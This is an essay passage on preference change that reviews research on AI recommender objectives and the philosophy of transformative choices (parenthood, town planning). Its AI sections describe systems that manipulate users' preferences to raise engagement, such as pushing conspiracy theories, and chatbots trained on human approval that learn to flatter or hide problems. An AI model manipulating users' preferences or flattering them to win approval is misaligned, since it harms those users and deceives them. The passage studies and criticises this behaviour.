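This is a small attitude grid, except that each number is a rating of a single step instead of a whole future. Suppose each step gets the score Bob would give it at the time. Doing nothing for three steps scores 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, because he hasn't changed yet, and then 100 twice, for a total of 100. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 800. Doing nothing scores higher only over one or two steps.

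Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about a person who can change once and can't change back. If she would give higher scores on average after the change than she ever could without it, a system that maximises the total over enough steps will change her. However strong her initial objection is, it subtracts only a finite amount from the total, while the gains keep accumulating.

Making the system less far-sighted doesn't reliably help. Clickbait pleases people briefly, then makes them distrust the system's recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will recommend it anyway. Counting later clicks as well discourages this, which Carroll and colleagues give as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

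### Scoring by the preferences of one moment

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings they use. Real-time reward, the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, scores each step by the preferences the person has when it happens. This is the diagonal view applied moment by moment. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come close to using this objective, because people click according to what they want at the time.

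Like the diagonal view, real-time reward needs a common scale. If we divided the influenced Bob's ratings by ten, showing him conspiracy theories would never be worthwhile.

An example in the paper's appendix has the same structure as Bykvist's case of the woman who would prefer marriage whether or not she married, but would be listless if she did. A person at first rates the AI system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction both before and after, but her ratings add up to 50 over ten steps of inaction and to 185 if the system influences her for nine steps and stops at the last.

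Bykvist responded to his case by giving up Dominance. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that all the person's possible selves share, so they take their case as evidence against real-time reward. The two responses are compatible if one is about what makes the person better off and the other is about how a machine should treat her. The influenced person may well be better off, as Bykvist would say, but it may still be wrong for a machine to influence her against the wishes of all her possible selves.

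Myopic reward also uses current preferences but looks only one step ahead. A system trained with it leaves Bob alone if he hasn't been influenced, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he already believes them. This training also makes the system worse at anything that requires planning, and designers can't always tell whether a system is myopic. If a recommender chooses each video by the predicted length of the whole session, and its owners keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as a far-sighted system.

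Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start, which is the present-standard view with "now" fixed at that moment. This protects Bob if he starts using the system before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he starts afterwards, the system keeps him one, and would pull him back if he drifted away by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on his later preferences might not end it, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

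An example adapted from Parfit shows that a system may change a person's preferences even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. If his assistant pushed him, he would become a poet and then hate it, rating each further step at −10. A system that used his initial preferences would push him anyway and keep pushing. It would change his preferences only as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

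Final reward uses the preferences the person has at the end. It gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores their earlier preferences. With Bob, the system scores higher by influencing him even in a single step, since the influenced Bob rates the influence at 100 and the uninfluenced Bob would rate inaction at only 10.

Derek's case is stranger because the best policy by final reward is to push him to write poetry until the last step and then stop. Stopping lets him regain his ambition by the end, so he approves of the years he spent writing even though he hated his work at the time.

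Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People read a chatbot's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Because they judge after reading, they can end up choosing an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides a problem. The comparison explains why training on approval can produce flattery, but it relies on simplifying assumptions, and a single answer may change a reader's beliefs without changing what she wants for its own sake.

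In the town's grid, real-time and final reward would both favour the city, because the grid assumes that attitudes stay the same throughout each future. The two rewards differ only for people like Derek, whose preferences change within a future.

The last objective in this group is privileged reward, which takes one set of preferences as correct and uses it throughout. Carroll and colleagues give coherent extrapolated volition as an example. An objectivist could also use privileged reward if she already knew what was worth wanting. But even the right choice wouldn't guarantee that the person kept those preferences. If we privileged the young Derek's ambition, the system would fulfill it, and he would lose the ambition as a result.

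### Scoring by several sets of preferences

To avoid lock-in without rewarding manipulation, a designer might score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. If several sets of preferences were possible, each would count in proportion to its probability. Carroll and colleagues call this natural shifts reward. Like Dorsey's principle, it excludes preferences that only the system's influence would produce. But Dorsey counts future preferences that will exist whichever option the person chooses, while this objective counts those that would exist under one option, inaction.

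Under the natural shifts reward, the system leaves Bob alone but still pushes Derek into poetry, because Derek would have kept his ambition without it. The system also gets no credit for helping people become better than they would have been otherwise, which is the purpose of a good tutor.

A stricter version, constrained real-time reward, considers only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. It picks whichever of these policies has the highest real-time score. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

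Both objectives also require us to know what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a recommender, which has to put something at the top of the page. Zwarthoed found the same difficulty in the idea of raising children without interfering.

The final proposal, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". The system may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats on some sets of preferences while doing at least as well on the rest. The method compares policies separately under each set of preferences, so it doesn't need a common scale.

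This is close to Bykvist's Dominance, with inaction as the baseline. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that staying undecided would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. But the rule prevents the system from helping whenever one possible self objects, even a self the person will never become. If a system could turn a generous woman into a miser, the miser's preferences would count against helping her give to charity, even though nobody intended to make her one.

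The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts out uninfluenced and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that step | Influence him | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Those held now, for one step only | Do nothing | Push him |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Do nothing | Push him |
| Final | Those held at the end | Influence him | Push him until the last step |
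| Privileged | One chosen set, here the starting one | Do nothing | Push him |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Push him |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Only the last two leave both men alone, and they would also leave alone many people who could use some help.

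### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but exercise would give her energy, and then she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but Bob's system to leave him alone. No rule that uses only the numbers can produce both results. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one formula for every case, since a general assistant will encounter both kinds.

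The model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. To know what to include, designers would also have to decide whether the cause of a preference matters and which preferences are worth having. The model also gives people no direct way to rate changes in their own preferences, though this may be easier to fix. If it did, Diana could say while still tired that she would be glad to become more energetic, and Bob could say that he never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist.

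Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between building systems that help only where every possible self agrees, which will often do nothing, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of getting it wrong. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Friends do help one another this way, but they don't adjust their advice to whatever raises a satisfaction score. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have commercial reasons to influence people that have nothing to do with those people's welfare.

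### What better information can't settle

A designer might try to avoid the trade-off by aiming for people's idealised preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works in cases where people discover what they like or correct a mistake about the world, as Alice would if she wanted fast food only because she wrongly thought it was harmless. A system could also try to work out what a person would come to want if she thought harder about her values.

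But people's preferences also drift, or change when people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in these cases the later preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. More information can't settle which preferences the system should serve. Using current preferences invites manipulation, and averaging over a person's successive selves requires weights, as it did for Pettigrew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what unites those moments in one life.

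One proposal is to stop using anyone's preferences as the basic target. An AI system would instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate those standards. The proposal has some merit, because people already expect different kinds of influence from a teacher and a shop assistant. A pupil can't reasonably complain that her teacher changed her taste in books. A role also gives designers something more definite to discuss than the total satisfaction of a person's preferences over a lifetime.

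Still, we can't tell from the role of a good assistant whether it should order Alice's fast food. Some people would expect an assistant to hold her to her first instruction, and others would find that insulting. The standards could also change as people got used to their assistants. A generation that grew up with systems that steered its tastes might negotiate rules that allowed more steering, and the people setting the standards would then have been shaped by the systems they were judging.

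### Telling a change of mind from noise

Some evidence supports the concerns raised in these papers about how digital systems affect people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies concern feeds, not assistants like Alice's, and they measured moods and opinions more than what people want for its own sake.

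To detect a change in preferences, researchers also need to know how steady people's preferences are when nobody is trying to change them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this for moral judgements by showing participants pairs of imaginary patients and asking which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including their years on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes.

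Each session had sixty pairs. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The study offered five sessions over up to two weeks, and the results cover the 404 people who completed at least three and passed the attention checks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in his favour. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see which features mattered to them. Models from sessions further apart tended to be less similar, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

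The instability made people harder for AI models to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. When the researchers trained a model on a single session, its errors for the unstable group also increased over later questions, significantly in three of four tests.

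Part of this difference is unavoidable. If a participant answers the same question differently one time in five, no model that sees only the question can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. So the result doesn't show that the models missed a real development in participants' values. The study also covered only a couple of weeks, and the participants weren't doctors and knew that their answers wouldn't decide whether any patient lived or died.

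Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in people's preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it should ignore. Changes are legitimate if they come from reflection or from adopting new values, and illegitimate if they come from tiredness, wandering attention or other morally arbitrary causes. The two can look the same. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were bored. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

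That would help separate reflection from boredom, but wouldn't be enough to detect manipulation. The influenced Bob might give the same answer every time and have plenty of reasons for it.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They therefore propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five limits on how it may change her.

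The most useful limit is epistemic integrity, which forbids a system from influencing people in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. This separates Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead her about anything. It doesn't help with Voorhoeve's Paul, who could become a banker without acquiring any false beliefs.

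Another limit, bounded influence, restricts how far and how fast preferences may move from what they would have been under some baseline policy. It would slow a system that was changing who a person is, giving her and others time to object. But the proposed formula compares only the average preferences expected with and without the system. If a system were equally likely to push a user towards either of two opposite political extremes, the average could stay the same, and the formula would then register no influence.

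Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end, the person wouldn't much prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. Because she judges by her final preferences, this requirement has the same weakness as final reward, and Bob would easily satisfy it after being influenced.

Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Alice's assistant could reduce her conflict by helping her keep to her diet or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Both would score the same on a measure of conflict alone.

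The last limit is empowerment. When a person's wants are unclear or unstable, the system should keep her options open instead of committing her to its best guess. This resembles Zwarthoed's reason for leaving children enough resources to change their minds. The advice is sensible when it is unclear whether Alice's new tastes will last, but keeping every option open would prevent her from committing herself to anything.

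Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch. They don't say how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much influence to allow, or which baseline to use, and they accept that each of these decisions involves a moral judgement. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention gives poor guidance when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since the system may then need to intervene to protect her agency. For teaching, they suggest that the system might be compared with a human tutor. That seems right, but anyone who chooses this baseline has already judged the tutor's influence acceptable.

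## How to deliberate when the choice will change the chooser

Ines is thirty-four, likes her life without children, and has to decide soon whether to have one. She could compare standards for judging her possible futures and still need a way to make up her mind. Most people would tell her to think hard about what each life would be like and choose the one she wants more.

### An outcome she can't picture

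In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that Ines can't choose rationally by following this advice, whichever option she picks. Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves the room. Paul thinks Ines, similarly, can't know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one. She can't learn this by looking after her nieces, because that is a different kind of experience.

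Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, teaches people what it tastes like but seldom changes what they care about most. Having a first child usually transforms people in both ways, so it is transformative in the full sense.

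To use expected utility theory, Ines must assign a value to each outcome. Paul argues that she has no rational basis for even a rough value for motherhood if what matters to her is how it would feel. Cautious rules don't help either. A nervous diner can order plain steak to avoid the risk of bad fish, but only because she already knows how both taste. Ines could list "wonderful" and "awful" as possible outcomes, but she wouldn't know how wonderful or how awful, so she couldn't weigh them against her present life.

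Ines could ignore her feelings and decide by how satisfied parents are, on average, compared with other people. The research Paul cites is mixed, but several studies found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than other people. By that measure, Ines should stay childless however much she longs for a baby. If the studies had found the opposite, a woman who had always dreaded motherhood would have to have a child. Paul finds both conclusions bizarre.

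She isn't advising anyone against having children. Someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate being a mother makes the same mistake as someone who has a baby because she is sure she would love it. People who have children because they want an heir or more help on the farm can avoid the problem, unless the experience turns out so good or bad that it outweighs those reasons.

### Choosing in order to find out

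In her 2014 book, Paul suggests that someone in Ines's position ask instead whether she wants to discover what motherhood is like and who she would become (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Ines can answer that from her current preferences. If she wants the discovery enough, she can have a child without predicting that she will enjoy it, and if she would rather keep the life she knows, she can decline.

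Curiosity about what an experience is like is a good reason to try Vegemite but a weaker reason to have a child, because the child will need her parents long after they have satisfied their curiosity. *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) argues that choosing for the sake of discovery neglects a person's moral reasons and her practical identity, the roles and commitments through which she understands herself.

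Curiosity is also an unclear guide. Being childless at sixty would be new to Ines too, and she can't discover both lives. She could even discover what it is like to be in prison. Paul can reply that nobody needs to try prison to know it is bad, but that is true only if people can sometimes rate an experience they haven't had.

Under this proposal too, Ines judges both futures by the preferences she has now, with a wish for discovery added. She gives no weight to what she would want as a mother.

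### Asking people who have done it

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that many experiences are as hard to know from the outside as Paul thinks. Ines has already loved people, lost sleep and been frightened for someone. She can learn the range of reactions to parenthood, from boredom to delight, and she has felt most of them before. She can also talk to parents who are like her. Chang thinks this is enough for Ines to judge roughly how good having a child would be, since she can at least be sure it is better than being boiled in oil.

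Chang has shown that Ines knows something about the value of having children. But Ines's actual alternative is a pleasant life without them, and what she knows is too rough for her to judge which is better.

Harman pointed out that a person who has raised a much younger sibling may have a good idea of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that for such a person, becoming a parent wouldn't be a transformative experience. Her reply preserves her definition but doesn't settle how many people her argument applies to.

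In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that similar experiences often give people enough partial knowledge to judge how desirable a new one would be. They also distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys what they see, but nobody can describe it, it would still be rational to look.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, builds this idea into the standard theory. He treats a person's own unknown utilities as one more fact about the world that she is unsure of, like tomorrow's weather. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the different ways Ines might turn out to value things. The expected utility of having a child is then

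Σᵢ P(uᵢ | child) × uᵢ(child)

She needs only the possible utilities and some evidence about how likely each one is, so she doesn't have to imagine any of these states of mind. Suppose a survey of people like her finds that 70% place a high value on being a parent and 30% a low value, which we can set at 9 and 1. Her expected utility from having a child is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. If she rates her childless life at 6, she should have the child.

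Paul objects that Ines would then be deferring to strangers instead of making an authentic choice. Pettigrew replies that Ines consults the survey to learn about herself. If she discovered that the respondents' values were utterly different from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on it, whereas someone who simply followed the majority would have no reason to stop.

This is convincing, but the result depends heavily on finding the right people to ask. Suppose that among parents who used to love solitude as much as Ines does, only 40% rate parenthood at 9. Her expected utility falls to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2, and she should stay childless. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a person doesn't know how likely an experience is to suit her unless she can rule out belonging to some exceptional group of this kind. Paul adds that researchers don't yet know which traits matter.

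Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. The vampires all tell her it is marvellous, but the bite may have changed what they want. Ines faces a milder version of this problem. If parents rate parenthood at 9 partly because it changed their values, even a perfect survey can show her what she would come to think, but not whether she should judge by those values or her present ones.

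Pettigrew accepts this, so he also weighs the values of a person's different selves. Paul thinks weighing them like the wishes of two people misses what troubles Ines. She wants to know whether to become that woman, rather than how much weight to give that woman's wishes.

### Trying, aspiring and committing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed such choices in "Big Decisions" (2006), before Paul wrote about them. She called a decision big if it would change the core of who someone is, he couldn't take it back, he knew both of these things when he made it, and the option he rejected would continue to matter to him. One of her examples is a man who put off having children because his friends had become dull after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became just as dull, but he was happy.

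She doubted that he could have worked out the right answer in advance, since the man before and the man after shared no standard. She had earlier written with Sidney Morgenbesser about "picking", as shoppers do when they take one of several identical cans of soup. She thought people might have to settle some of the largest questions in their lives in a similar way, with no reason to favour either side.

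A person can still be reasonable about how she proceeds. Ullmann-Margalit recommends making the change more gradual and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before they marry. So Ines might spend a month helping a friend with a newborn, or foster a child for short periods. This would correct some of her mistaken expectations about nappies and sleep. But having a child of her own is a step she can't try out first or reverse.

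Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people rarely acquire a new value through a single decision. They work towards it over months or years, guided by what she calls proleptic reasons, which depend on a value they don't yet fully grasp. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. She must already care a little about classical music to sign up, but she takes the class because she knows she is missing most of what is good about it.

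On this account, Ines should consider whether she already has some sense of what parents see in their children. If holding a friend's baby makes her feel there is something she would like to understand better, she has a reason to move towards motherhood, and she will go on learning to value it long after the birth. If she feels nothing like this and only expects that a baby would convert her, she doesn't have this reason. Having it would distinguish her from Pettigrew's reluctant man, whom a government nudges into adopting, because he isn't trying to value anything new.

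Aspiration therefore gives a person's present preferences some authority while still letting them change. But a young man drawn to a cult may also sense that its members understand something he doesn't. To explain why Ines should trust this feeling and he shouldn't, we would have to say that children are worth loving and the cult isn't, which brings us back to the question of what is worth wanting.

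For cases where even that question has no single answer, Chang proposes that people can create reasons, within limits, by committing themselves. Most theories of rational choice assume that people choose for reasons and can't create a reason just by choosing. If they could, a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang thinks people can create reasons when their other reasons don't settle the choice, because neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal.

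If Ines's two possible lives are like that, she can commit herself to having a child, which gives her a reason that another woman in her position might lack. The commitment itself changes her, before she has any new experience. Chang compares this kind of choice to that of a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone, and who may become a different person by making that choice.

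Suppose Ines is mildly curious about motherhood, does not yet see any value in babies, and trusts the survey of people like her. Paul would tell her to have a child if her curiosity is stronger than her wish to keep her present life. Pettigrew's sum comes out in favour of having the child if she gives her future values full weight. Ullmann-Margalit would have her look after someone else's baby first, and Callard would say that she does not yet have an aspirant's reason to become a mother. Chang would let her commit to either life, provided neither is better.

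Borrowing the baby is the best place for Ines to start, because it is easy to do and may change the results of all the other methods. It might give her some sense of what she is missing, or show her that she isn't like the parents in the survey. If it does neither, she may only be able to choose and commit herself to the choice. This is easier to defend in her case than in the council's, because she will live with the result herself, while the council would be choosing for people in the future city or beside the forest who haven't committed themselves to anything.

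### How well people predict their own tastes

All this advice works better if people can foresee how they will change. In "The End of History Illusion" (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values or favourite things had changed over the past ten years, and others how much these would change over the next ten. Then they compared, for instance, the change that 28-year-olds predicted with the change that 38-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted.

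In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others, asked about the band they had liked best ten years earlier, would pay only $80 to see it now.

The main comparison is between younger people's predictions and older people's memories, and the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this against an American survey that tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The changes it measured were close to what the older participants in their own study remembered and larger than what the younger ones predicted. But the check covered only personality, not values or tastes, which matter more to Ines.

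Uncertainty about the direction of change can also explain some of the gap. Suppose a man rates his love of travel at 5 and is sure the rating will change by two points, but has no idea in which direction. His best single guess about his future rating is still 5. If a questionnaire records this as a prediction of no change, it makes him look more naive than he is. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who knew his taste in music would change should pay less now for a future concert by a band he may have stopped liking by then.

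Economists have studied a related error called projection bias, in which people expect their future tastes to be too much like their present ones. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a simple form in 2003:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility with future tastes + α × utility with present tastes

Here α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who thinks her tastes will never change. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had found the bias among office workers in Amsterdam, who chose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who would be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. A study of mail-order clothing found that people who ordered winter clothes on colder days were slightly more likely to send them back.

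Nobody knows how large α is for a love of forests, and its value for an appetite for snacks is a poor guide. But even a modest bias would matter to the council. The residents would rate the city 10 once they lived in it, but their present rating of 2 will lower their prediction to 10 − 8α. If α is more than 1/4, their prediction will be below 8, and a council that holds the diagonal view will keep the forest by mistake. If α is 1/2, they will predict a 6, and the forest will seem better however the council weighs present and future.

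So the council shouldn't ask residents to imagine how they would feel in the city. It would learn more from a similar town that built such a city thirty years ago. Danaher argues in *Axiological Futurism* that scholars should systematically study how human values may change. This research would improve the forecasts of a council planning for people born in forty years, but it wouldn't settle whose values the council should serve.

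### Looking for something everyone can accept

The philosopher William MacAskill has asked how a whole civilisation should make choices of this kind. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes isn't enough, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would be a tenth as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future after survival as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

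This is a good reason to think about what future people will want, as well as whether they will exist. But the calculation requires a scale on which one future is a tenth as good as another, and people at different standpoints would use different scales. Today's residents might consider the city a wasted opportunity, and the city-dwellers might think the same of the forest.

Even without an agreed scale, people can look for options that every standpoint favours. If a quarrying company offered to buy the forest and all three groups in the grid would hate the result, the council could refuse without settling any other question. But the council can't use this test to choose between forest and city, because the groups disagree about them.

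A compromise can narrow the dispute. Suppose an official proposes building a smaller quarter on an old railway yard and leaving the forest alone. People now rate this at 7, and the people who would live with it would rate it at 9. If w is again the weight of the people choosing now, the railway yard scores 9 − 2w, the forest 8, and the city 10 − 8w. The yard wins whenever w is between 1/6 and 1/2. Without this option, a councillor who set w at 0.2 would vote for the city and one who set it at 0.4 would vote for the forest, but with it, both would vote for the yard.

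MacAskill has also written about compromise on a much larger scale, in which groups with different values divide up resources so that each gets most of what it wants. This works for people who want some forest and people who want some city, but it fails if someone thinks building another city anywhere would be wrong. The town's future residents also can't take part in the bargain, so present people have to make it on their behalf.

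### Steps the town can take back

Like Ines with the borrowed baby, the council could try a small part first, building some of the quarter to see what happens. Suppose it builds in stages, and people's attitudes shift in proportion to the share built. When that share is x, they rate the all-forest future at 8 − 5x and the all-city future at 2 + 8x.

| Share of the quarter built | Rating of the forest | Rating of the city |
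|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| A fifth | 7 | 3.6 |
| Two-fifths | 6 | 5.2 |
| Half | 5.5 | 6 |
| All | 3 | 10 |

The two ratings cross when x is 6/13, or about 46%. People who look at what the council has built will want to stop and replant up to that point, and to finish beyond it. So a step can become irreversible because people no longer want to reverse it, even if the town could still afford to.

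This makes small steps less neutral than they seem. A council that stops a fifth of the way through, asks everyone, and takes the answer seriously is running a trial. But if it keeps building until people approve, it will get their approval at about the halfway mark, whatever they thought at the start. Ullmann-Margalit called it "drifting" when people go through a great change bit by bit without ever deciding on it. To avoid this, the council should set a date in advance for the real decision, and that date should fall well before the ratings cross.

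The council also couldn't easily undo the loss of the trees. It can pull down a street in a month, but an old wood takes centuries to grow back. The first stage should therefore go on land where little would be lost.

Because the council can build later but can't restore the forest, it also has a reason to wait if it may learn something. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping such an option open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose the council holds the diagonal view and thinks there is a 60% chance that people would rate the city at 10 and a 40% chance that they would rate it at only 5. Building now has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, the same as keeping the forest. If the council waits until it knows, it can build in the good case and keep the forest in the bad one, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.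 Waiting is better as long as the delay lowers the expected score by less than 1.2.

In this case, people who disagree about the city can agree on what to do next. Those who hold the present-standard view would keep the forest anyway, and those who hold the diagonal view would keep it for now. But their reasons differ, and they will disagree again about what to do if it turns out that people would rate the city at 10.

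### Time to reflect

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that before humanity makes any permanent commitment, it might ideally go through a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from disaster and can work out, by argument and experiment, what a flourishing society would be. He compares humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices now could affect the rest of a very long life. He worries most that people will lock in the values of their own time, as a slave-owning society might have done if it had been able to.

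In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a crazy idea. He argued that to prevent irreversible changes everywhere, some authority would need great power over everyone for a very long time, and it might not give that power up. People who had grown up under its rules might not want it to. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem when he notes the paradox that a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as those that protect free argument, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

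The comparison with a teenager also has a weakness. An essay in The Philosopher points out that the comparison presents what we owe to future people as if we owed it to ourselves, and calls it an allegory rather than an argument. A prudent teenager saves money that she will later spend. The town's present residents would give up their forest for other people, or make other people give up a city, and prudence doesn't tell them how much to give up.

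Reflection is much less dangerous at the scale of a town, which can postpone a building project for ten years without a world government. In that time, the residents could visit cities, hear from people who had moved to or from them, and find out whether they dislike cities or only badly run ones. They could also apply the reversal test to their attachment to the trees. Some would change their minds, and the council would have better data for its decision.

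The delay still isn't neutral. The residents would be reflecting beside the forest, and another ten years of children would grow up loving it. Families who need homes now would go without. If the council wants to be fair to the people who might love the city, it should say beforehand which findings would lead it to build, and set a date to review them.

Sometimes the findings will decide the matter. If visits and trials showed that even people who had lived in such a quarter for years rated it at 5, every row would favour the forest or come close to it. In the original grid, however, the numbers already allow for mistakes, so ten years of reflection wouldn't change them. The council would learn nothing by waiting, and putting off the decision again would amount to choosing the forest.
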